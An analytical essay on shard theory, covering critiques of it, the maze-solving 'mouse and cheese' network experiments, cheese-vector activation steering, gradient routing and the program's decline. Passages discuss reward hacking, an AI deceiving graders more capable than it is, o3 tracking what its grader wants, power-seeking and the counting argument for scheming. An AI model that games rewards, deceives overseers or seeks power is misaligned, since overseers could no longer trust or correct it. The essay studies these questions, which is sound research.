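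Richard Ngo objected that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly restated the existing assumption among machine learning researchers, especially deep learning skeptics, that neural networks are just a set of heuristics. Turner replied that he had always taken the skeptics to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas he meant heuristics that connect and build on one another until they amount to intelligence. He was also interested in the order in which they form. In the juice pouch example, turning around becomes useful to the baby only once it can grab what is in front of it.

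This separates Turner from the skeptics, but many people who train large networks also expect them to learn useful procedures and combine them. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) suggests that much of the theory can be restated in ordinary terms. Its author had found shard theory "slightly esoteric and confusing" and couldn't see why an agent trained on reward wouldn't optimize for it. The distinction between direct and amortized inference resolved this. Direct inference works out the best action afresh each time, while amortized inference stores answers and reuses them. Policy gradients use amortized inference, so shards can be understood as cached behaviors. This makes the idea easier to test, but it also supports Ngo's view that much of it was familiar.

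### What a shard is

As far as Chan could tell in December 2022, nobody had a very precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. Pope and Turner hadn't specified what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, or what formula combines the bids. Chan admired their ambition, but he didn't know how to identify a shard in a neural network or even in himself, and the theory didn't match his inner experience. He recommended finding a formal definition, even a toy one. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher and critic of the theory, found Chan's summary useful enough to offer him a $3,000 prize for it.

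Fabien Roger, who works on AI safety, asked whether shards explain anything that a comparison with AlphaGo doesn't. He described AlphaGo as having one part that learns to choose moves, largely by prediction, and another that learns from occasional rewards to estimate how good a position is. Shard theory seemed to replace the second part with a set of shards, but that part is a neural network, and neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts anyway. He considered whether it might be harder for separate parts to reflect on one another, but thought this was a weak distinction because people don't do much of that either.

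The baby's choices illustrate his point. The juice shard bid 2 for reaching when the pouch was in view and 0.5 when it was in a bag. A single value network that accounts for whether the pouch is visible could produce the same two numbers, and the baby would behave identically. Telling the two apart would require examining the network's internals. If the juice shard is a separate part, switching it off should reduce its bid to 0 and leave the bid of 1 for crawling to the adult unchanged, so the baby reaches for the juice 27% of the time. In a more tangled network, removing whatever responds to juice would also change the baby's interest in adults.

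One reader thought the theory was broadly right but wanted a mathematical version, because without one it would be hard to use in alignment. The reader asked how many neurons are in a shard, whether that number changes, and whether training ever moves neurons from one shard to another. A LessWrong writer offered a partial answer, picturing a trained system as a continuous spread of possible agents with somewhat different values, and shards as the regions where those agents are densest. On this view, asking exactly which neurons belong to a shard is like asking exactly where a town ends. The proposal still needs a way to measure the density.

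*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* separates the claims that need the concept of a shard from those that don't, so that readers can accept some and reject others. Its author considers shard theory a theory of how human values form and a way of thinking about alignment. The author thinks it might also become a theory of how trained agents get their values, but that it makes too few concrete, formal predictions so far.

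Asked about evidence, a defender of shard theory said the best way to falsify it is through its assumptions. If the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning, the reasoning fails. If evolved modularity is true, meaning that evolution built the mind out of many specialized mechanisms, shards probably explain little about what people value. Testing the theory directly is harder because a person's shards depend on their whole history of rewards, and a suitable history could produce almost any set of values.

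Anyone who gives that reply concedes much of the objection. A theory that can fit nearly any set of values after the fact predicts little about what a particular person will want. The excuse about unknown histories also doesn't apply to neural networks, because experimenters choose every reward and can record every update. Chan suggested looking for shards in small agents like the ones Langosco and colleagues trained, and the theory's proponents have since tried something similar. Vagueness remains a serious problem until someone can say in advance what would count as a shard.

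### How reliably training shapes values

Pope and Turner's alignment plans require that shards exist and that trainers can predict which ones a training schedule will produce. Chan doubted that trainers could predict this. He cited small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 on a twelve-hour clock is 2. The networks solve the problem by turning numbers into waves of particular frequencies. Neel Nanda's network, a transformer, used five main frequencies. Chan trained four more on the same data, showing each network all the data at every step. Three used four frequencies and one used three, a difference that only the random starting weights could account for.

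The kind of network also mattered. A small transformer learned to add with three to five frequencies, whereas a simpler type of network with about as many weights used up to 50. Shard theorists have sometimes claimed that values depend relatively little on the network's architecture, and this result makes that harder to believe. However, all of these networks give correct answers, so their difference in method doesn't show that two agents trained alike would want different things. An experiment by McCoy and colleagues, which Chan cites in favor of the theory, is more relevant to that question. They fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT with different random seeds and the training examples in different orders, and the copies generalized to new cases in different ways. This supports the thesis that the path of training matters, but it also suggests that the result is hard to control.

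Chan also expected, as Christiano did, that training would favor agents that pursue reward. He thought more varied tasks would strengthen this effect, because fewer other things would always accompany reward. Byrnes replied that programmers will notice reward hacking, at least when it is easy to detect, and change the training to avoid it. Chan answered that the programmers must be judging the agent by some second measure, so they end up selecting for the sum of that measure and the reward.

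Turner disputed the comparison between the two kinds of selection. The algorithm uses the reward to change the network directly, while the programmers use their second measure only to decide which run to keep or when to stop. Choosing the best of 12 runs provides at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. A long series of weight updates provides far more.

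Turner also objected to selection arguments more generally. Wolves with sniper rifles would leave more offspring, but wolves won't evolve rifles because no series of mutations would produce them. Similarly, he thought, one can't predict that an agent will seek reward without knowing how training could lead it to do so. Like his reply to Christiano, this argument works better for a robot with no concept of reward than for a language model.

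Another reader objected that shard theory resembles training on human approval and shares its flaws. People acquire cooperative values partly because they live among others of roughly equal power, who notice and punish bad behavior. An AI much smarter than its trainers could deceive them and get rewarded for it, which would strengthen whatever led to the deception. One reply was that developers decide every reward an AI receives, which gives them far more influence over it than people have over each other. Turner added that, if shard theory is true, something like training on approval is the only process known to have produced human-compatible values, so anyone who argues that it can't work in AI should explain why it has worked in people.

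The reader had already suggested an explanation, that people can't reliably deceive one another. That difference matters most for an AI more capable than its graders, and controlling the rewards doesn't remove it.

### Heritable values

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory's assumptions about people. He argued that Pope and Turner had revived the idea of the mind as a blank slate, in which genes supply a few simple rewards and experience determines the rest. His evidence was heritability, the share of the variation among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' scores on a political questionnaire correlate at 0.4 and fraternal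 twins' scores at 0.2, a simple method estimates heritability by doubling the difference, which gives 0.4. In this case shared genes explain all of the identical twins' similarity, and growing up in the same home adds nothing.

Miller wrote that political values are about 40% heritable, and that researchers have also found heritable variation in moral, religious and economic values and in tastes in food and partners. A 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49%, and the home that twins shared typically made little difference. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thought shard theory implies the reverse, that the influence of genes should fade as experience accumulates.

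Turner had already replied to a similar objection by comparing values with mathematical skill. Mathematical skill also appears to be heritable, but he doubted that evolution had hardcoded it, since our ancestors had little use for it. Genes could instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how neurons are randomly wired at the start. Similarly, the way engineers set a neural network's initial weights affects what it learns, even though those weights don't contain the answers.

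Heritability figures don't show whether people inherit values directly or inherit rewards from which they learn values. If every baby had the same innate circuit for enjoying sugar, the heritability of liking sugar would be zero, because genes would explain none of the differences between babies. If two children inherit slightly different rewards for novelty, their politics might diverge without either having inherited a political opinion. Miller himself notes that behavior genetics explains variation in traits, not how traits develop.

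The rise in heritability with age is also compatible with learning from reward. Suppose one child finds reading slightly more rewarding than another does, and so reads more. If the first child's interest in reading grows by 20% a year and the second's by 10%, then after ten years the first child's interest is 6.2 times what it was and the second's is 2.6 times. One commenter on Miller's essay also argued that the innate rewards themselves change with age without any learning, as when sex drive increases at puberty.

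Miller's weaker objection was that Turner's argument about genes proves too much. Turner argued that genes can't locate a learned concept such as death, and so can't attach fear to it. Miller replied that by this reasoning evolution couldn't have designed a heart or a spine either, since genes can't scan for those. But Turner's argument depends on concepts forming through experience, in places that may vary, whereas a spine grows in the same place in every body. Miller had better evidence from brain imaging and gene studies, which find heritable differences in wiring across the whole cortex, including the areas that Pope and Turner described as mostly random at birth.

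The theory's proponents replied that he had misread them, because they had only claimed that the cortex starts out *locally* random. The commenter who mentioned puberty illustrated a similar idea with image-recognition networks. Designers choose how the layers connect and build in the assumption that nearby pixels are related, but the weights start out random, so the network still learns from scratch. This reply keeps the assumption but weakens it. If genes determine the large-scale wiring and how each region learns, they could considerably influence which values people tend to develop.

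That bears on Pope's hope of giving AI human values by copying the process that forms them in people. One sympathetic reader thought the theory needed an account of how genes influence values, and asked whether an AI could acquire the settings that evolution chose and how far off its settings could be before its values stopped resembling ours. Shard theorists have no answer yet. They argue that studying people can teach us about AI because both learn by similar local updates to networks that start out nearly random. The more the inherited settings matter, the less that similarity supports the comparison.

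Miller also questioned what the theory explains about wireheading. He called people the "world champions at wire-heading", because billions of them spend hours a day on social media, television and video games. The same reader answered that the theory isn't about this. Millions of people know that electrodes in the brain's reward centers could give them intense pleasure, but the reader knew of nobody who had them implanted for fun. Like Pope and Turner, the reader attributed this to the values people already have when they learn about the electrodes. Miller replied that the theory should then explain why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others don't.

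The reader accepted that the theory is incomplete without an account of whatever genetic differences produce such variation. The electrode example is also weaker than it looks, because brain surgery is dangerous and expensive and requires a willing surgeon. Most people might refuse it for those reasons alone.

Another objection is that shard theory gives too little weight to language. One commenter who agrees with much of the theory thinks that people mostly learn their values from the words and customs of their society, which large groups developed over a long time to live together. On this view, these values build on innate drives, and language extends them to abstractions such as justice. Pope and Turner could include language, since they assume that the brain learns concepts by prediction, but their account of value formation relies on sugar, smiles and other simple rewards. A child taught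 that lying is wrong may care about honesty before any reward has done much to strengthen that value.

### What happens as agents become more capable

In a 2023 AXRP interview, Filan and Pope discussed whether superhuman AI will look like a ruthless, coherent utility maximizer or more like a mixture of context-dependent desires. Many critics of shard theory accept the second description for current systems but doubt that it will remain accurate.

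Soares argued that niceness is unnatural for a mind to learn, and he thought the same of the other shards that the theory's proponents hope to instill. He later made four objections to Turner's plan for an AI that values diamonds. The first was that the plan wouldn't produce a generally intelligent AI, because training that is always about diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds.

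Turner's plan partly addresses this objection, because it starts with a large pretrained model and moves on to harder tasks such as chess. Since 2022 developers have made models far more capable in roughly this way, by pretraining them and then applying reinforcement learning to many tasks. But if the model learns to think by playing chess and solving mazes, training strengthens whatever thoughts help with those tasks, and those thoughts may have little to do with the diamond at the end.

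Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer on decision theory, asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer, either because its shards agreed on a compromise or because some of them took over. Turner thought many such agents would, but he considered this a mild claim. In his example, an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, and its dog shard makes it daydream at work. The agent earns one unit per hour and splits its earnings equally between dogs and diamonds. If it works for eight hours, it can spend four units on each, but only three if it daydreams for two of those hours. Both shards do better if the agent stops daydreaming, so it has a reason to become more consistent.

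Turner thought the agent would choose a utility function as a tool for making its own decisions well. It wouldn't choose one that led to a result it could foresee and its shards would strongly oppose, such as a universe filled with tiny, meaningless dog-like and diamond-like shapes. He therefore worried less than Yudkowsky about a maximizer going to strange extremes.

Dai raised three problems. The shards might not be very smart, and might choose a bad utility function by mistake. They might choose one that suits the AI but not us. Competition might also force AIs to become more like maximizers before they were ready. Turner's argument does little to answer these objections. The agent's caution covers only the consequences it can foresee, and it protects what the shards care about, whether or not people would want it protected.

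Another critic asked what would happen if a shard learned a slightly distorted version of human values, which could be disastrous if the AI later pursued it single-mindedly. Turner separated the worry that an AI's values must be exact enough to withstand a search for any plan that exploits their flaws from the worry that treating people well might depend on many details the AI has to learn. He thought the first requirement was hopeless, but also unnecessary because he didn't expect realistic agents to run such a search against their own values. He agreed that learning the details could be very hard. He added that he wanted to recognize "an obvious shard theory landmine" if he hit one.

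Turner still thought that an agent with several shards influencing its decisions would be easier to align, because the more shards it has, the more likely it is that some of them are good for people. If each of five shards independently had a 20% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one was would be about 67%. This helps only if the aligned shard keeps influencing the agent's decisions, and Byrnes thought it might not.

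Byrnes agrees with much of shard theory, including that planning agents trained on reward end up with desires that don't fit together, and that they will try to protect their current desires if they are self-aware and think ahead. But he points out that people also try to get rid of desires they don't approve of, such as cravings for junk food or impulses to be cruel. An AI might do the same to make itself more coherent, and the desires it discarded could include its concern for people. It wouldn't need access to its own code, since people already have ordinary tricks for breaking habits.

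One commenter answered that rewards also shape how values interact, so trainers could teach an AI not to suppress some of its desires. Byrnes thought this was worth investigating but harder than teaching it to like diamonds. Trainers can guess what an AI is thinking about when it looks at a diamond and reward it accordingly, but they would need powerful tools for reading its internal activity to do the same when it considers its own preferences. Another commenter said that if they could modify themselves, they would probably keep a few goals, such as having a positive impact, gaining money or power and becoming very good at some skill, and give up the desire for good food or revenge. They worried that the goals worth keeping were the ones that felt most like maximizing something.

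Chan included a version of this takeover among the theory's own theses. A shard for health may keep a person away from the candy store, so the shard for candy never becomes active and gets no reinforcement. In his toy model, each shard has a score, and the probability that the agent follows a shard depends on its score. If two shards start equal, the agent follows each half the time. Once reinforcement has raised the health shard's score 3 points above the candy shard's, the agent follows the candy shard only about 5% of the time. Chan wasn't sure whether the more agentic shards would win this way or merge with the others.

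Some of the criticism is therefore that shard theory is incomplete rather than wrong. Ngo thought its proponents were so keen to rebut the view of agents as rational maximizers that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Pope and Turner had written that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Ngo wanted an account of everything between a thermostat and an agent with goals. His example was ordinary moral concern for other people, which in some people develops into systematic utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever brings the greatest total welfare.

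Another commenter said the theory has a hole in the middle. In the commenter's view, everyone already expected AI to begin as a crude bag of heuristics and end up as something like a rational agent, without knowing what happens in between. Shard theory starts with simple rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that hold beliefs and negotiate with one another, so the commenter argued that it leaves the same transition unexplained for the shards themselves. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. He said he had more ideas than he had published and was working on pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect.

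A LessWrong user asked whether it was time to reassess shard theory, now that language models write out their reasoning. In the most detailed reply, a commenter called the theory a fairly good description of how people usually behave and how current language models make decisions, but a better theory of animals than of adult humans. The commenter argued that the theory doesn't rule out a more intelligent agent reflecting, becoming coherent and maximizing some goal, or forming an accurate concept of reward and pursuing that. The commenter considered these the default results of greater intelligence, and thought that the conclusions people had drawn from the theory so far had probably caused more mistakes than progress.

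The evidence from o3 supports the second possibility more than the first. Its growing attention to graders is what we would expect if reinforcement kept strengthening a shard concerned with graders. But the evidence doesn't show a single coherent goal replacing the others, since o3's behavior still varied a great deal between tests.

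## The experiments and the slowing of the shard theory program

Turner and Pope's group began experiments before the essay on human values came out. In the summer of 2022, David Udell, Michael Einhorn and Pope were the core of Team Shard, which was part of SERI MATS, a program in which newcomers to alignment research work under a mentor. John Wentworth was the official mentor, but the group was loosely defined and drew in other researchers around Berkeley. The group wanted to write down what the theory predicted, then train agents on different reward schedules and see which values each schedule produced.

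Their first evidence came from an agent that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft. At its best, it could gather materials and make a diamond pickaxe in four minutes. When Karolis Ramanauskas gave it a stack of diamonds at the start, it still punched trees and made basic tools. That fits the idea that agents come to value the steps that led to reward. But OpenAI had also rewarded the agent for the intermediate steps, and a pickaxe needs a wooden handle, so even an agent that valued only pickaxes would need to punch some trees.

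The team then trained an agent on CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agent had run to the right and ignored the coin. They planned to offer it several things that had accompanied reward and watch which ones it would go out of its way for. Shard theory mostly predicted that the agent would pursue all of them, and an agent that pursued only coins would have come close to refuting the theory. The team soon switched to text adventure games, partly because it had overlooked how much Langosco and colleagues had already shown.

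One reader doubted that such games could test the theory. Most machine learning researchers already expect a weak agent to follow rough stand-ins for its reward. The reader argued that if shard theory is false, it will be because agents drop those stand-ins as they get smarter, and that an agent that plays CoinRun isn't smart enough to show this.

### The mouse and the cheese

In the program's third round, Turner mentored Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer. The three worked with Monte MacDiarmid, who later led the 2025 paper on cheating that spreads to other bad behavior, to study a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO. The network moves a mouse from the bottom-left corner through random mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. In training, the mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5-by-5 block at the top right. The network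 has 3.5 million weights and no memory, and it sees the whole maze at once.

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues reported that when they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. In one maze it came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner. The team had expected to find one shard for cheese and one for the corner, and at first dismissed anything else as an exception. They later called this a mistake, because the mouse sometimes went to neither place.

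In October the team published a paper under the same title. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked at 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, when it was few steps from the decision square, and when it was close to that square in a straight line.

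The first two distances don't tell us much about shards, because an agent with one fixed set of preferences, which liked both cheese and the corner and disliked walking, would also change its choice with the length of the walk. The straight-line distance tells us more. Suppose the cheese is six steps from the decision square in two mazes, but in one of them it is just behind a wall, two squares away. An agent that counts steps would treat the two mazes alike, but the network is more likely to go for the cheese in the maze where it is closer in a straight line. Turner had proposed testing for this before the project began because, according to shard theory, a shard is activated by situations that resemble past ones in which it earned reward.

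That prediction wasn't unique to shard theory. A reader who answered Turner's questions about the network before the results came out also expected straight-line distance to matter, reasoning from the network's design. The network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighboring parts of the image, and a rule like "go to cheese that is nearby in the picture" is easy for it to learn. The reader had talked with the team and warned that this might have influenced the answers. The effect of straight-line distance was also the least certain of the three. In an April 2023 analysis, the team had low confidence in it and said their statistical methods weren't rigorous, although the paper found it in most of more than a dozen similar networks.

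The team's own theory failed to predict one result. They expected the mouse to care less about cheese when it was far from the corner, since it had always found its cheese there. But after they controlled for the other distances, the mouse went for the cheese *more* often when the decision square was far from the corner. They wrote that they were confused by this. One reader had given the expected effect only a 35% chance.

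### Editing the network

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. About halfway through the maze network, 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the positions matching the cheese's location in the maze. Looking through the rest by eye, the team found eleven channels that did this.

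Mini and colleagues tested what the channels do by replacing the channels' values with values from another maze while the mouse was at a decision square. The replacement changed the mouse's most likely move in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore mostly carry information about where the cheese is, though they must carry some other information too. An earlier version of this test had shown a smaller difference than Turner expected.

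The team then set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a large positive value, as though there were cheese at that point on the map. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked well for targets near the top right and less well elsewhere.

Mini and colleagues scored these edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the target:

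score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means about a 1.3% chance of reaching the target without a wrong step, and 0.695 means about 2.6%. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also have ways of finding cheese that the team hadn't located.

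A reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, since a channel that changes when the cheese moves seems to encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that a motivation has to be built out of parts that aren't motivations themselves, and that he uses "cheese-seeking motivation" for whatever part of the network draws the mouse to a place that normally contains the cheese. On that definition, changing the belief changes the motivation. But a mouse that sought only cheese would also have a map of where the cheese is, and someone could mislead it in the same way, so the edits don't show that the network has several goals. The evidence for several goals comes from the mouse's behavior.

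### What readers had forecast

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (March 2023), Turner asked readers to guess the team's findings ten days before the team published them. One question was whether the network planned for a single goal, had several goals that became active in different contexts, or did something weirder. Four readers gave a probability for the single goal. One gave it 80%, and the other three gave it 10% or less. Of those three, two favored something weirder, at 70% and 99%, and one favored several goals, at 60%.

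The finding that the mouse has no single goal was roughly what most of these readers already believed. It supports shard theory's first claim, that a trained agent is well described in terms of context-dependent influences, but it doesn't favor shard theory over the ordinary view of networks as collections of heuristics. Readers were more surprised by how easy the network was to steer. Turner had asked whether, in at least three quarters of mazes, the team could send the mouse to a range of places by editing no more than 0.01% of the activations. Five readers gave probabilities from 1% to 40%. The single edit to channel 55 changed 0.003% of the activations and often worked, though the team hadn't measured whether it worked as widely as the question required.

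The forecasts also leave open whether shard theory itself made good predictions. Turner has said that he wouldn't have tried the project or its interventions without the theory, and that he thinks the team looked for shards and found them. He hadn't yet worked out carefully how much credit the theory deserved, which he said would depend on his preregistered predictions. The team promised a later post comparing their predictions with the results, but none appears among the posts LessWrong files under shard theory. Another reader had suggested that the team write down in advance what they would expect if a given assumption were false, so that they couldn't explain away a wrong prediction afterwards.

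Some critics thought the result would disappear in a more capable agent. One offered to bet at even odds that Dreamer, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, would train a mouse to get the cheese more than 90% of the time. Another expected that a small change to the training would produce a pure cheese-finder. Turner doubted that many such changes would do so, and thought the Dreamer result wouldn't matter much for shard theory as applied to language models. But the bet is the better test of what the theory's proponents hope for in AI, because if somewhat more capable agents pursue a single goal even in a maze, trainers can't count on several shards surviving in far more advanced systems.

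### From the cheese vector to language models

The most influential result began as Turner's first idea for changing the network. He ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. He called the difference the cheese vector. When he subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

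At the starting square this is trivial, since it restores the activations for the picture without cheese. But the team computed the vector only at the starting square and kept subtracting it as the mouse moved, when the activations were different. Random changes of similar size made the mouse's behavior incoherent, so the vector's effect was specific. It also worked in other mazes when the cheese was in about the same place. Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector keeps the network from detecting cheese in one part of the picture, which would also explain why adding it did almost nothing. At the end of March, Turner presented a second vector that drew the mouse to the top-right corner when he added it, and showed that he could use the two together.

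The team wondered whether the same arithmetic would work on language models. They could run a model on prompts that lead to nice answers and on others that lead to nasty ones, take the difference in activations as a "niceness vector", and add it whenever the model writes. In January 2023 Turner thought there was a 60% chance that such a method could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% in early March, because other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later. In May the team published results on steering GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, by adding an activation vector, and a post on steering Meta's Llama 2 followed in January 2024.

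This became its own field, usually called activation engineering. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge almost constantly, because engineers had amplified the activity inside the model that corresponds to the bridge. Turner then returned to the maze post to claim credit for having seen the method's importance early, and complained that researchers cite the maze and GPT-2 work too seldom. His forecast was good, but the maze post credits earlier work, including "steering vectors" that Subramani and colleagues had used to change the style of sentences, and cites research on a "truth vector" as the inspiration for the idea. The method also does not depend on shard theory, since adding a vector could change a model's behavior whether the model has many shards or one goal.

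Gradient routing, which Turner and others published in December 2024, is closer to the theory's original purpose. Chan's complaint had been that nobody knew how to find the shards in a network. With gradient routing, engineers decide where the network will learn something. They multiply each weight's update by a mask, m, before applying it:

new weight = old weight − α × m × gradient

For text about hacking, for example, m could be 1 for the weights in one chosen region and 0 for all the others. The network would then store what it learned from that text in that region, which the engineers could delete after training. Hypothetically, trainers could use the same method on the rewards for approaching diamonds, and they would then know where to look for the diamond shard. The method is useful even to people who don't believe in shards, but it did change Turner's mind about one part of shard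 theory. He raised his estimate of how likely it is that genes can reach learned concepts.

### Whether the program slowed

As of March 2026, LessWrong users had filed 54 posts under the *Shard Theory* tag. One is a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, and the others are much more recent.

| Year | Posts under the tag |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24, all from July onwards |
| 2023 | 20, of which 19 by mid-June |
| 2024 | 6 |
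| 2025 | 3 |
| 2026, to March 24 | 0 |

In the twelve months from July 2022, LessWrong users posted 43 essays tagged "shard theory", or about 3.6 a month. Over the next 33 months they posted 10, or about one every three months. This list may be missing some posts, because users apply tags unevenly and LessWrong's tag index gave a total of 72 for shard theory in August 2026. Even if all 18 missing posts were written after June 2023, the rate would be only about a fifth of what it had been.

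The recent posts are also less about the theory itself. The three from 2025 are a dialogue by Byrnes about whether certain kinds of reward produce scheming AIs, an essay on thinking about agents as crystals, and a call from Turner and Alex Cloud for mentorship applicants. Of the six from 2024, one is about whether shard theory is true of people and another is a search for shard-like behavior in small reinforcement learning agents. LessWrong still describes shard theory as "an alignment research program", in an entry edited as recently as January 2026. This record suggests that the program had slowed sharply by the summer of 2023 and has not recovered.

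### What Turner and Pope did next

Turner moved to Google DeepMind, where he has worked on methods for controlling what models learn. He also continued his earlier work on reward, for example by mentoring the 2025 project in which a model trained only on honest answers learned to cheat more. In November 2024 he argued that an AI might seek power for its own sake, using the same reasoning as in the juice shard example. If gaining resources or control comes shortly before reward on many tasks, training may strengthen the pursuit of power itself.

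Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when Filan interviewed him in June 2023, and his research applied language-processing methods to data about species and their genes. In much of his writing on alignment, he has disputed arguments that advanced AI will probably be disastrous. In August 2022 he argued that evolution is a bad analogy for how AI will turn out. In March 2023 he published a long reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky predicted that AI would kill everyone. He and Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, later argued that AI would be easy to control.

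In February 2024 Belrose and Pope criticized the counting argument for scheming. According to this argument, a model that behaves well in training is probably a schemer, because a great many goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training and betray people later, while only a few are goals its designers want. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has learned to answer a set of yes-or-no questions and is then given ten new ones. Only one of the 1,024 possible sets of answers is entirely correct, yet trained networks do far better than chance on new questions. Training doesn't pick at random among everything that fits the data, so the number of possible bad goals is weak evidence of which goal a network will learn.

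Turner made similar points in a March 2024 essay, where he argued that many arguments for existential risk from AI are wrong. His reply shares with shard theory the view that one has to look at what training actually reinforces. It doesn't answer Christiano's argument, because Christiano appeals to a difference in reward between two policies and doesn't count goals. It also can't show that the goals training favors are good ones.

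### Explanations for the slowdown

Turner gave his own explanation in an exchange with Ngo. He said he had more to write but got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. He felt "gaslit" by people who told him that everyone already knew his ideas, or that they had invented them long ago, but who didn't seem to him to understand them. He didn't think he was getting many of his intuitions across. Theoretical progress also seemed less important when he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards. He was sick of posting on LessWrong and decided to "just get results empirically".

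The dates fit this account well. The tag page lists eight posts by Turner alone between July and mid-December 2022, and just two afterwards, one of them an April Fools' joke. He ran the cheese vector experiment in January 2023. His complaint about the theory's reception also has a basis, since Ngo and the reviewer who found little original in it had both said roughly what he describes. But he learned from the Annual Review of 2022 posts that more people had valued his shard theory essays than he had realized, and he didn't go back to them. By then he had also found the evidence of situational shards that he had wanted, which removed one reason for putting theory second.

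The appeal of experiments explains this better than burnout alone. In the maze experiments, Turner found a technique he could apply to language models immediately, while the theory's hardest question was still open. The team wrote in March 2023 that they next wanted to understand how the cheese circuits interact with the rest of the network to produce a decision. That is the question of how shards bid, and answering it would have tested the theory more directly than anything they did. The October paper mostly dealt with finding and steering the cheese channels.

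Turner's change of mind about language models probably came too late to have caused the slowdown. In his review of the reward essay, written for the same Annual Review, he said he was "less wedded" to thinking about which shards will form and making sure they don't care about bad things such as reward. He had come to expect that the most important AIs would be language models combined with tools and with scaffolding, the ordinary software that lets a model carry out a series of actions. He expected the model itself to have no goals, which would leave fewer shards to worry about. But he had already stopped writing regularly about the theory a year earlier, so this change explains at most why he didn't resume.

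That reason is also weaker now. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks, and during that training o3's behavior came to depend more on what it believed its grader wanted. It is again a practical question which influences training builds into a model and when they become active. Shard theory was an attempt to answer that question, but the name has not come back into wide use.

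Shard theory's ideas may have survived under other names. Activation engineering had 102 posts on LessWrong by August 2026, more than shard theory, and gradient routing has its own literature. But both are techniques that don't depend on the theory's distinctive claims, such as that shards bid for plans or that values depend heavily on the order of experiences. Mallen and Shlegeris's kludges, which have many separate motives, are closer to the theory. However, kludges are only one of three possible outcomes in their model, whereas Turner and Pope expected something like them in general.

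A few people still want to make the original idea precise. A recent LessWrong proposal starts from a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a language model's network. If those changes mostly turn existing circuits up or down, researchers could search them for patterns that recur across many updates. The proposal is to call those patterns shards.

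## What votes, reviews and links record

The reward essay did better than Turner and Pope's September 2022 essay, "The shard theory of human values", on every measure that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum publish. Its lead in karma is fairly modest and has hardly changed in years. Its lead in comments is wider, and the Annual Review ranked it 44 places higher.

### Karma and comments

In December 2023, the reward essay had 341 karma and 62 pingbacks, and the shard theory essay had 238 karma and 42 pingbacks. The later figures come from November 2025 copies of the *Shard Theory* pages on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, each of which collects Turner and Pope's twelve posts.

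| Measure | Reward essay | Shard theory essay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong karma, December 2023 | 341 | 238 | 1.4 |
| Pingbacks, December 2023 | 62 | 42 | 1.5 |
| LessWrong karma, November 2025 | 378 | 261 | 1.4 |
| Alignment Forum karma, November 2025 | 94 | 74 | 1.3 |
| LessWrong comments, November 2025 | 127 | 67 | 1.9 |
| Alignment Forum comments, November 2025 | 88 | 33 | 2.7 |

Both essays gained about a tenth in karma over the two years, so the ratio between their scores stayed about the same. Hardly anyone was publishing on shard theory in that period, while people were still arguing about the other essay. The main shard theory essay had 266 karma by August 2026. Old posts pick up upvotes from new readers and seldom lose any, so a rising score is weak evidence that an idea is in use.

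Karma also inflates over time. LessWrong users published 5,330 posts in 2022, compared with 1,703 in the first year that the Annual Review covered, and users of a bigger site probably cast more votes. Readers who have earned karma since 2022 also cast stronger votes now than they did then. This has little effect on comparisons between the two essays, which appeared about six weeks apart, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those of posts from 2015 or 2025.

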